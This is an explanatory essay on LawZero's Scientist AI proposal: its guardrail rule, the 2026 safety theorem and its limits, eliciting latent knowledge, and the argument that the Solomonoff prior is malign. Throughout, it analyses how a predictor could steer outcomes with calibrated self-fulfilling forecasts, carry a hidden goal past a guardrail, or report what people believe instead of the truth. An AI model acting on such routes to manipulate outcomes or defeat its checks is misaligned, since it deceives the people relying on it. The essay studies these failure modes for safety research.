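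If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can release the one closest to being consistent. In the stylised pandemic example from earlier, that answer is 0.5, even though releasing that forecast would not prevent the outbreak.

All of this depends on the Predictor answering correctly about events that never happened. Nobody has observed how depositors react to an oracle's forecast of 0.9, but Bengio and colleagues assume that whatever governs future events also governed similar past events, so the Predictor could learn from how depositors reacted to old newspaper stories. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction changes the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. The March overview calls the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical answers an open problem.

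### What it takes from earlier oracles

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI as similar to the AI oracles that Armstrong and his co-authors had studied. Scientist AI is meant to predict as if it had no effect on the world, much like a counterfactual oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues credit Armstrong and O'Rorke with using counterfactual questions, and also want the training signal to be myopic.

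Scientist AI doesn't need erasures, because its developers fix the data before training starts. Wei Dai's objection to archives, that they go out of date, still applies. The June paper's solution is to train a new Predictor later on a larger dataset, which may include events that the old one's answers influenced. Within a single training run, developers must not add such events to the data or choose between versions of the Predictor according to how the released answers turned out. The second rule prevents the kind of selection that taught Krueger's short-sighted learners to cooperate. A developer can follow it, but if several companies sold such predictors, customers might choose between them by how their answers turned out.

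One suggested form of training also uses a stop-gradient. The first part would teach the Predictor to explain the past, and the second would use those explanations to predict the future. A stop-gradient between them would prevent errors about the future from altering beliefs about the past. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this is enough to meet their formal definition of consequence invariance, the property that training never favours a predictor because of the effects its released answers would have.

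Scientist AI takes nearly the opposite approach to LCDT, whose agents assume that they can't influence anyone. The Predictor should be able to predict exactly how its answers would influence people, but its training should give it no incentive to use these predictions.

### How much of it exists?

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that building in honesty only requires a different training objective and a different way of processing the data. Both are still incomplete. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the data processing, which they call contextualization, but give no completed algorithm. Such an algorithm would have to sort an enormous amount of text into facts and communication acts with very few mistakes. The researchers also require the training objective to have a single minimum, at the Bayesian posterior, but don't specify the objective's formula.

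The 2025 plan had a short-term track that avoided some of this work. Developers would first fine-tune an existing language model to propose explanations and use it as a guardrail, and train the full system from scratch later. The June paper's safety argument applies only to a Predictor that doesn't start from a pre-trained language model. According to the paper, experiments with a fine-tuned model could still show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. But they wouldn't show whether a system trained from scratch could learn enough from contextualized data.

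LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, mentioned experiments that would test the assumptions but reported no results. One proposed test checks whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation. Later that month, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

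As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. The only experimental paper on its research page is about whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. So it is unknown whether a Scientist AI would predict as well as a language model that cost the same to train. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle, because contextualization adds information about sources without removing the original words, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this.

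## What does the 2026 safety proof for Scientist AI establish?

The case for Scientist AI's safety rests on a mathematical argument in the June paper by Bengio and colleagues, since there are no results from a trained system. A Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would be honest, but training only approaches the posterior. Every network produced during training makes errors, and some combinations of errors might let a disaster happen. The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the network at any given training step has such a combination.

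The bound is the product of two quantities that nobody knows how to calculate, so the value of the proof depends on the reasons for thinking their product is small.

### Futures that the prior cannot tell apart

In March, Fornasiere and colleagues informally described consequence invariance as a property of the training. In practice, it means that training must not favour a Predictor because of the effects of its released answers. The June paper adds a mathematical definition.

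Suppose the village will toss a fair coin next month to decide whether to dig a new well north or south of the road. Nothing in the data bears on the toss. A "shuffle", written σ, relabels the possible futures, for example by exchanging heads and tails. It must leave the past unchanged and give every event the same prior probability after the relabelling as before. Exchanging heads and tails meets both conditions, but exchanging "the old well contains arsenic" with "the old well is clean" doesn't, because whether the old well contains arsenic is a fact about the past.

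A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

It must therefore give "north" and "south" the same probability. A Predictor that gives 60% to "north" breaks the rule, while one that answers 50% to every question obeys it and is useless. The Bayesian posterior also obeys it, because it is calculated from the prior P₀ and the data D, and a shuffle changes neither:

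P₀(σy | σx, D) = P₀(y | x, D)

A randomly initialised network will almost certainly break the rule, so Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training instead. Relabelling the futures by σ must not change the loss J of a Predictor Q, so J(σQ) = J(Q). The updates must also treat Q and its relabelled version σQ alike.

This invariance rules out an objective that favours one future over another when a shuffle can exchange the two. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first one's answers makes future A more likely and releasing the second's makes future B more likely. An objective that favours A gives the first Predictor the lower loss. After a shuffle that exchanges A and B, it would have to give the second the lower loss. But an invariant objective gives each Predictor the same loss as before the shuffle, so it cannot favour A.

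Bengio and colleagues have not worked out exactly how the informal ban relates to the formal rule. They describe the rule as strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour, and say they may eventually want to relax it.

### A random walk that follows its forecasts

The paper illustrates the rule with a counter on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. Any released forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual probability of that step. A Predictor could therefore steer the counter while staying calibrated. To bring it to 5, the Predictor would forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

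One shuffle exchanges left and right and turns each released forecast q into 1 − q. It is allowed if the prior treats all forecasts as equally likely. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | counter at z) = 1 − Q(right | counter at −z)

so its forecasts at 3 and −3 must add up to 100%. A Predictor that steers towards 5 forecasts 75% at both places, which breaks the rule. One that steers towards 0 forecasts 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, which the rule permits. The rule also permits steering towards whichever of 5 and −5 is nearer. That Predictor doesn't prefer right to left, but it still pushes the counter away from the middle.

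Allowing more shuffles gives more protection. For example, if the counter moves around a ring and a random spin after deployment sets its starting point, every rotation of the ring is an allowed shuffle. An invariant Predictor must then make the same forecast everywhere on the ring, so it can't steer towards any particular spot.

The nervous depositors have a mirror symmetry too, provided the newspaper always prints a forecast. A forecast of 0 makes a run 10% likely, and a forecast of 1 makes it 90% likely. If the prior again treats all forecasts as equally likely, an invariant Predictor must give a run the same probability as no run, so it can only give the honest answer of 0.5. If a forecast of 1 instead made a run 95% likely, no shuffle would exchange "run" and "no run", and the rule would no longer exclude announcing a run.

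Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many shuffles map an event to a different one that people can describe in a question. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The rule also does not correct bias in the prior. If the prior favoured one self-fulfilling forecast, the posterior would too, and it would still count as invariant.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

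Designers describe the harmful event, H, in ordinary language. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of the Predictor's two estimates of H, with the answer released and with it withheld, where

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by at least a threshold α. The example below uses α = 0.5.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
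|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 30% | 41% | 0.48 | Release |
| 50% | 51% | 0.04 | Release |

For rare harms, the rule depends on the ratio between the two risks. This suits catastrophes that should stay extremely rare, but it is lenient when the risk is already high. For example, the third answer in the table raises the chance of harm by eleven percentage points and is still allowed.

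In LawZero's toxin example, releasing the answer led to a 30% chance of harm. Under this rule, the decision also depends on the chance of harm without the answer. If that were already 29%, the increase would be about 0.05, and the scaffold would release the answer.

The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. If villagers are about to drink from a poisoned well, withholding the answer could kill them. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

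The paper also acknowledges that choosing H is very difficult, and that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that H doesn't have to be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. Training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding H, so the Predictor has no incentive to look for loopholes in the definition. This answers the worry about loopholes, but the theorem doesn't protect against harms the designers left out of H.

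### Dangerous Predictors and loss bands

Thousands of answers may together do great harm even if each does little, so Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use. They count a Predictor as dangerous if the log-odds of H are more than A_safe higher when the scaffold uses the Predictor and its guardrail throughout than when the scaffold withholds every answer.

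The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior, which may be wrong. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior may give it a low probability, and a Predictor that exposes people to it may therefore not count as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues next sort Predictors by their loss, which is 0 for the posterior and positive for every other Predictor. They divide the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width, so that all the Predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall.

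They can then define the two quantities in the theorem:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among randomly initialised networks that haven't been trained.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction. In every band and at every step, the dangerous fraction among trained Predictors must be at most C_bad times the fraction among untrained ones.

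C_bad measures only whether training favours dangerous Predictors over safe ones with about the same loss. It doesn't count movement into bands with lower losses, because training is supposed to cause that.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a million, the bound is 0.001. The three-band example below shows why.

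| Loss band | Share of trained Predictors | Dangerous fraction among untrained networks | Highest possible dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Middle | 9% | 0.5 in a billion | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| High | 1% | 0.1 in a billion | 0.1 in 1,000 |

The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the last column, weighted by the second, and is at most 0.000946. The average can't exceed 0.001 no matter how training distributes the Predictors among the bands, because no entry in the last column exceeds 0.001.

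The general proof has the same steps. For each band B, let P(B) be the probability that the trained Predictor is in that band. Then

P(dangerous) = Σ P(B) × P(dangerous | B)

≤ Σ P(B) × C_bad × (dangerous fraction among untrained networks in B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P(B) = C_bad × R_shell

The first inequality uses the definition of C_bad and the second uses the definition of R_shell. The last step holds because the bands' probabilities sum to 1. The proof also assumes that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability at initialisation.

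If C_bad were a billion instead of a million, the bound would be 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1. The paper requires C_bad to be finite, but this hardly helps. If, in each band, at least one in 100 billion untrained networks is dangerous, a C_bad of 100 billion meets the requirement whatever training does, because no fraction can exceed 100%. With an R_shell of one in a billion, that C_bad gives a useless bound of 100.

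The proof does not use consequence invariance, honesty or contextualization, which are only reasons to expect the two quantities to be small. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one assumes the limit on C_bad, and say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem supports only the claim that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them much. LawZero is less careful in its plain-language account, where it concludes that "SAI training does not produce a schemer".

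### Ten thousand errors or one mistake

R_shell is expected to be small because serious harm should require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health support chatbot that gradually makes 100 healthy users severely ill, despite having a Predictor as its guardrail. They suppose that this takes 100 dangerous replies to each user, so the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors, each letting a dangerous reply through.

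If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence accounts for almost all of that tiny number. The errors may have far fewer than 10,000 separate causes:

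| Independent causes of the 10,000 errors | Fraction of Predictors that make all of them | Bound if C_bad is a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000, which is no bound at all |

A neural network's errors often have a common cause, because it uses the same weights to answer every question. If a Predictor hasn't learned that it is harmful to encourage lonely people to avoid their friends, it will misjudge that advice for every user. Generalisation lets a network judge conversations it has never seen, but it also carries the network's mistakes over to them.

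One simple mistake could disable the guardrail completely. The two harm estimates are for questions that differ only in whether the scaffold releases the answer. If a network's output doesn't depend on this difference, both probabilities are the same, so the increase in log-odds is always zero and the scaffold releases everything. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting networks with estimates near 50% so that few begin with very low estimates of harm, but this doesn't prevent the mistake, because two estimates of 50% also give an increase of zero.

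Training should eventually correct this mistake, because the paper requires a minimum share of training questions to be about the harm that released answers might cause. Developers could also test for it before deployment. But the theorem is supposed to cover every step of training, and partly trained networks that know some chemistry but ignore the effects of their answers may not be rare.

A hidden goal is another possible common cause. An inner optimiser whose goal was for the chatbot to harm its users would have a reason to misjudge each reply as it came up, so 10,000 errors wouldn't have to be separate accidents. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan harder to carry out. But the guardrail's question may include a history of earlier answers, and the same weights would produce the same goal each time.

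Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because any source has to produce the same rare pattern. If the goal appeared in the Explainer's statements, people could find it there. If it didn't, the Predictor would have to give false estimates, which would increase its loss, and keep those estimates consistent with its answers to paraphrased and related questions.

How much these false estimates add to the loss depends on how many training questions they affect. Suppose 1% of the training weight goes to questions about harm, and one in 1,000 of those questions concerns the relevant kind of conversation. An average loss of 1 on these questions would add only 0.00001 to the total. This would hardly affect which band the Predictor falls into, although training would still put some pressure on the Predictor to correct the estimates.

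### A geometric version of the argument

An appendix to the June paper gives a geometric argument for sparsity. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If Predictors with arrows of equal length have equal loss, the Predictors in a band form a sphere. A Predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large share of its arrow's squared length lies in the dimensions that matter for harm.

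In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random arrows have a share close to the average. Suppose there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for harm, so the average share is 1%. If a Predictor must reach a share of 2% to be dangerous, the appendix's formula puts the dangerous fraction below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. This calculation assumes that the errors point in random directions, though it doesn't multiply the probabilities of separate errors.

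Bengio and colleagues recognise that this assumption may fail. If harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes, many more Predictors in a band will have them, and the sparsity can collapse. The number of dimensions may also be smaller than it looks. The appendix starts from the astronomical number of possible questions, but a network with a billion weights can change its answers in at most a billion independent directions, and its answers to related questions will usually change together.

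### Could training favour dangerous Predictors?

Even if dangerous Predictors are rare among untrained networks, training might make them more common. Consequence invariance is the main reason to expect C_bad to stay small. Nothing in the training signal refers to the effects of deployment, so training cannot directly select for Predictors that would cause harm.

Training could still favour dangerous Predictors indirectly, because it responds to features such as the network's errors, the size of its gradients and the curvature of the loss, and dangerous Predictors might happen to share some of these. Bengio and colleagues expect the number of coordinated errors the harm requires to limit any such coincidence. This limit is loose. If C_bad were e raised to that number, 10,000 errors would make C_bad about 10⁴³⁴³. The bound would still be tiny if the dangerous fraction were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but not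 if it were 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

An older argument gives a reason why the coincidence might not be small. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of special-purpose rules. If this is right, training could favour planners because planning helps with prediction, even without rewarding any consequence of deployment.

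It may not be right, since a program can predict a grandmaster's plans without having plans of its own. But the theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it takes C_bad as given.

A reader of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected instead that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. For example, a Predictor that consistently underestimated the risks of one technology would approve harmful answers about it as reliably as a Predictor with the goal of getting people to use it. In the theorem's terms, such a bias is another common cause of many errors, and it doesn't require a hidden goal.

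These objections predate the theorem or address the wider proposal. No detailed independent analysis of the theorem seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### Is the honest posterior itself safe?

The safety case also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if it used the posterior itself. This assumption is about thousands of answers together, and the limit on each answer doesn't guarantee it.

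Suppose the scaffold releases 1,000 answers and each raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, far below a threshold of 0.5. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A risk of one in a million becomes about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. With a budget of 0.5 for 1,000 answers, each could add at most 0.0005 to the risk. This works if the answers' effects are additive, but a developer would have to show that they are. The Predictor would also have to estimate risks precisely enough to detect such small changes. Otherwise, the scaffold would have to withhold many harmless answers.

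If the guarded posterior were dangerous, most Predictors in the lowest band would probably be dangerous too, because training moves Predictors towards the posterior. R_shell would then be close to 1, and the theorem's bound would be vacuous.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small or assume anything about loss bands. If training brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior, and the guarded posterior is safe, then the guarded Predictor becomes safe in the limit. But much like the theorem for BoMAI, this result gives no date by which the system is safe.

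The paper also assumes that training brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, so that the share of questions with large errors shrinks towards zero. From this it proves that confident mistakes become rare, such as being 97% sure of something to which the posterior gives only 85%. The guarantee covers an average over the questions people are likely to ask, so a Predictor could meet it and still be badly wrong about an unusual question. Some unusual questions, such as one about a new pathogen, might matter far more than ordinary ones.

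LawZero claimed when it announced the paper that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The limit result supports this for a Predictor very close to a safe posterior. Earlier in training, greater accuracy could make a Predictor less safe. A random network is mostly harmless because its answers contain no useful information, but a Predictor that has learned chemistry faster than it has learned to judge risk could be more dangerous than one that has learned neither.

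### How someone could test the claim

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could disprove their claim. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each narrow band for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end up. If they found many, R_shell could not be as small as claimed. They could also check whether gradients or other features available to the training program predict which networks are dangerous. If so, C_bad may be large.

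A search that finds no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. If 1,000 independently trained Predictors all turned out to be safe, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 are dangerous. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a billion are dangerous would take about three billion Predictors, all of them safe.

R_shell is even harder to measure directly. It concerns untrained networks, including those that happen to have a low loss, and a random network almost never forecasts as well as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are. Researchers would also have to decide whether each network was dangerous, which depends on posterior probabilities that nobody can calculate exactly. They would probably use a small artificial world where the exact calculation is possible,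 but the result might not hold for a much larger network.

### What the proof leaves out

The sparsity argument covers harms that need many errors or very large ones, but it is much weaker for harms that need only one. If a single correct recipe is enough to make a nerve agent, the guardrail has to fail only once, and the odds against 10,000 coordinated errors are irrelevant. LawZero lists one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse among the risks that the argument doesn't cover by itself, and says that the proof is not an absolute guarantee.

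The theorem also takes the prior and the data as given, so it offers no protection if someone deliberately gets false claims recorded as facts. Bengio and colleagues think it would be hard to choose data that steer the posterior towards a particular effect, and that this is very unlikely to happen by accident. But they exclude such attacks from the analysis, along with questions written to trick the Predictor.

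The guarantee covers a single Predictor. It doesn't show what would happen if two newspapers each used one to forecast the same bank run, or if a chain of Predictors relied on each other's answers. Two systems could each satisfy the theorem and still affect each other in ways that neither system's safety analysis included.

The proof also doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the wider proposal for not adequately considering what would happen if it succeeded. People who want an agent could write a scaffold that uses an honest Predictor's forecasts to pursue their goals. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work, which LawZero says it has already begun.

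## Would an accurate predictor report the truth or what people would say?

The safety proof assumes that when the Predictor gives a probability for "the well contains arsenic", the number is the probability that the well contains arsenic. It could instead be the probability that a well-informed person would say so. The two agree in nearly every case that people can check, so training may not favour either. They differ when the system has information that people lack.

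### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using a diamond in a vault. An AI guards the diamond, and part of the AI, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To forecast well, the predictor may have to keep track of things the camera doesn't show, such as a thief who has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The owner would like to know about those things as well as what the camera will show.

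So she trains a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions. For many recordings, she asks "Is the diamond in the vault?" and rewards the reporter for matching her own answer. Two very different reporters could do well. A "direct translator" gives the answer represented in the predictor's activity, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video.

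| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the third case, where the video fools the owner too, separates the two reporters. If she includes such cases in training, she rewards the human simulator for being wrong. If she leaves out every case she is unsure about, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the result to a coin flip, since nothing in training favors the truth over what the questioner believes.

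A second camera helps somewhat if the owner uses it to label the recordings but never shows its footage to the predictor. Suppose that, from the first camera alone, the predictor assigns an 80% chance that the diamond is there, while a person watching the same video would be certain it is. Reporting 0.8 has an expected Brier loss of 0.16, and reporting 1 has 0.20, so training now favours the direct translator. But a reporter could instead learn to estimate what a person with both cameras would conclude, which is again 80%. That reporter does just as well until a thief fools both cameras.

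Preferring the simpler reporter may not help either. A direct translator has to translate the predictor's concepts, which may be nothing like ours, into English, whereas a human simulator needs only a model of a person. One group of proposals tried to penalise human simulators because their workings could be reused for other tasks, such as predicting how unsure people are. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a human simulator that would avoid this penalty by scrambling its workings so that they can't be reused. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, the scrambled simulator will still be simpler and faster than the translator.

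An accurate predictor may sometimes have no knowledge to elicit. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that tampers undetectably with every sensor and feeds each one the reading it would have shown if nobody had acted. After that, what happens to the diamond doesn't affect the readings, so tracking it wouldn't help a predictor trained only to forecast them. Even a perfect translator of the predictor's knowledge might then have nothing to report about the diamond.

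*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training with feedback only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Developers can't give direct feedback about things they can't observe, so an agent that simulates the evaluation can score as well as an honest one. Both can be fully capable, so greater skill doesn't give the honest agent a higher score.

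The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is or rule out methods that look inside the model. According to the paper, its results also apply to Scientist AI, even though Scientist AI is not meant to be an agent.

### What each design learns to predict

One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that has jammed and always reads "no wind". Suppose a counterfactual oracle has a model that includes the fault and gives a 60% chance of wind tomorrow. After an erasure, an automatic system will score its forecast against the gauge. A forecast of 0.6 would receive a penalty of 0.36 and a forecast of 0 would receive none, so the oracle forecasts 0. This correctly predicts the reading, but it is useless to a sailor who takes it as a forecast of the wind.

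Erasing the answer before anyone reads it doesn't help, because the problem doesn't depend on readers. Scoring the forecast against a second weather station would make 0.6 the best answer again, unless that station's gauge had jammed too. Bank runs are hard to miss, so the record of one is almost the same as the truth. The two differ much more when the record is somebody's judgement, such as which of two research projects did better.

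A myopic system trained on approval learns to predict approval. Suppose the operator in BoMAI's sealed room believes that water can't contain arsenic if it tastes normal. The system has inferred that the well is poisoned, but it predicts a reward of 0.9 for answering "clean" and 0.4 for answering "poisoned", so it answers "clean". Cutting off later rewards doesn't prevent this, because the operator's mistake affects the current reward. The system might get a higher reward by explaining the evidence, but only if the operator can follow it.

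MONA has an additional weakness here, because its overseer approves each step without seeing its results. If villagers later fall ill because of the advice, their illness won't lower the reward for it. Ignoring later outcomes keeps training from rewarding manipulation, but it also keeps training from correcting the overseer's mistakes.

An ordinary language model is instead trained to predict the text that a person would probably write. *Article review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* gives the extreme example of an AI that writes, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish.

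Scientist AI is supposed to avoid all these substitutes. Nobody grades its answer about the well, so it has to learn what "the well contains arsenic" means from how the statement helps explain everything else.

### The argument from compression and consistency

Suppose 1,000 people report whether a compound is poisonous, and each is right 90% of the time. If a model treats the reports as unrelated, each yes-or-no answer takes one bit to record, or 1,000 bits in all. Adding a single hidden variable for whether the compound is poisonous takes one more bit but reduces each report to about 0.47 bits, which brings the total down to roughly 470 bits.

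Bengio and colleagues expect that an accurate predictor would generally report the truth rather than what people would say. What people believe is usually caused by how the world is, so one fact can explain claims made in many languages and decades, as well as measurements that nobody commented on. Facts also have to be consistent with each other. It can be true that one person called a compound poisonous and another called it harmless, but the compound can't be both.

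The system also uses the same English sentence to express what someone claims and to state the fact itself. Bengio and his co-authors argue that learning a single representation for both is the most efficient way to compress the data. If the system gave "the compound is poisonous" some other meaning, that meaning would have to fit every paraphrase, translation, implication and contradiction of the sentence, and a better fit to the data would have to justify the extra complexity.

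In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio contrasted Scientist AI with the original diamond problem, where the hidden variables have no names and nobody knows where to look for them. In Scientist AI, the variables have English names, which is a real advantage, but a name doesn't guarantee that the variable represents what people expect.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Imagine a district where every arsenic kit has the same flaw and also turns red for a harmless mineral. The mineral is present in 20 of the district's 1,000 wells, and everybody believes that those wells contain arsenic. The sentence "the well contains arsenic" could now have two meanings inside the system:

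- Arsenic is present in the water.
- People who tested the water would conclude that arsenic is present.

If the data contain only kit results and what people said about them, the second meaning is simpler, because it explains all 20 false alarms without the extra rule about the mineral that the first meaning needs. If that rule takes 30 bits to state, the second meaning starts with an advantage of about a billion to one. A system with no other evidence has no information about the mineral either, so its answer is mistaken but not deceptive, and there is no latent knowledge to elicit.

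The hospital's records show that people who drink from the 20 wells stay healthy. If the system also has to explain these records, it needs a variable for the real poison and a rule about the mineral, whatever the English sentence means. Its model then represents the 20 wells as safe. But compressing the records doesn't determine which variable is named "the well contains arsenic", because two versions of the model that differ only in that naming fit the records equally well.

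The best evidence for the first meaning is that people talk about being wrong. Sentences such as "everyone thought the well contained arsenic, but it didn't" would make no sense if "the well contains arsenic" meant only that people think it does. Bengio and colleagues have this kind of consistency in mind, and requiring it should rule out the crudest human simulator.

The sentence could still mean something subtler, such as "people would conclude that the well contains arsenic after every check they know how to make". This meaning allows for people being wrong today and discovering it tomorrow. A predictor that used it would be the reporter that simulates an owner with two cameras. It would give the true answer wherever people could eventually find it, and fail only where every check they know of would mislead them. Those are some of the cases for which people would most want a superhuman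 predictor.

Requiring the training objective to have its only minimum at the posterior doesn't remove the difficulty. Such an objective would penalise any Predictor that knew the posterior probability of arsenic and reported something else. But the posterior is a distribution over statements, and someone still has to show that the statement about arsenic refers to arsenic and not to what people would say about it. Bengio and his co-authors list that as an assumption that developers should test, and acknowledge that they haven't fully resolved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

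### Does safety need a complete solution?

Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that an accurate predictor would report the truth. He imagined a predictor that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It is trained only on statements whose truth is certain, so with enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be correct. On his account, the predictor could at worst answer "unknown" when it has the information to answer, perhaps because it has learned to report only what people could deduce. A guardrail can handle this by blocking anything for which the answer is "unknown".

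Future harm is rarely certain either way, so he asks about its probability, which has a definite value. "This action will cause an accident" may not yet be true or false, but "The posterior probability of an accident is between 0.90 and 0.95" already is, because the prior and the data determine that probability. A predictor that is reliable about such statements could be reliable about risk.

The asymmetry is convincing for mathematics. People who check proofs carefully seldom become certain of false theorems, so a predictor that copied their verdicts would mostly err by saying too little. But people are often confident and wrong about the physical world, and a predictor that had learned to report informed opinion would repeat their mistakes with full confidence.

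Suppose a user asks how to stop a village's well pipes from rusting, and the answer recommends a coating that all experts consider safe. The Predictor has learned enough chemistry to predict that the coating will make people ill. Without the answer, the chance of serious illness in the village this year is 1%. As in the previous section, the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by at least 0.5.

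| How the Predictor understands the question about harm | Chance of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people fall ill? | 20% | 3.21 | Withhold |
| Would informed people expect illness? | 1.2% | 0.18 | Release |
| 97% weight on the second meaning, 3% on the first | 1.76% | 0.58 | Withhold |

The last row supports Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the Predictor remain uncertain when a meaning is unclear, rather than settle on one reading. If it does, even a small weight on the right meaning is enough to stop this answer. The claim that safety needs only a partial solution therefore depends on the Predictor being uncertain about what the question means. The argument about confident answers doesn't guarantee that uncertainty, because training never labels the hidden statements.

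They also reply that a drift in meaning is dangerous only if it is coordinated towards the particular harm, and that such coordination is rare. But one misreading makes a human simulator wrong about every action whose dangers people underestimate, even if the simulator isn't aimed at harm. The misreading is the kind of common cause that weakens the safety bound, and it is simple enough to arise in training.

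Consistency constraints do protect against a more deliberate deceiver. When the Predictor reasons through the Explainer's statements, each step has its own probability, and the steps have to fit together. A chain of reasoning that looks plausible throughout but reaches a false conclusion should break these constraints and raise the loss. A consistent human simulator wouldn't break them, since experts can hold a coherent but mistaken theory of pipe coatings.

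### Could agents take over the prior?

So far, the posterior has been the standard for honesty, and the worry has been that the Predictor might not report it. An older objection is that the posterior itself may be the wrong standard.

The Solomonoff prior considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops an argument by Christiano that agents could gain control of this prior. Some very short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of these universes. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using the prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output a copy of that person's data, followed by a false prediction that leads to a decision they like.

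Their program has matched the data perfectly so far, so only its length affects how much weight it gets. The honest program has to describe our physics and then locate our instruments in our universe. Theirs describes a universe with simpler physics and locates the place where its inhabitants write their output, which they can choose to make easy to find. Nobody knows which program is shorter, but if theirs is shorter by 10 bits, it gets about 1,000 times the weight.

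One reply is that a program that makes a false prediction loses its weight as soon as the truth comes out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a theorem that when the true sequence is deterministic and computable, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it. But if that program is thousands of bits long, the bound allows thousands of mistakes, and the agents may need only one, which they can make when they choose.

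The incentive to interfere with a prediction also depends on the stakes. It is weak for 64 random bits and stronger for a guardrail that controls access to dangerous knowledge.

Others doubt that the prior is well enough defined for the argument to work. A program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed the 10 bits that decided the comparison above. Nobody can compute the prior exactly either. The usual answers are that different versions of the prior agree after enough data, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these answers are in tension.

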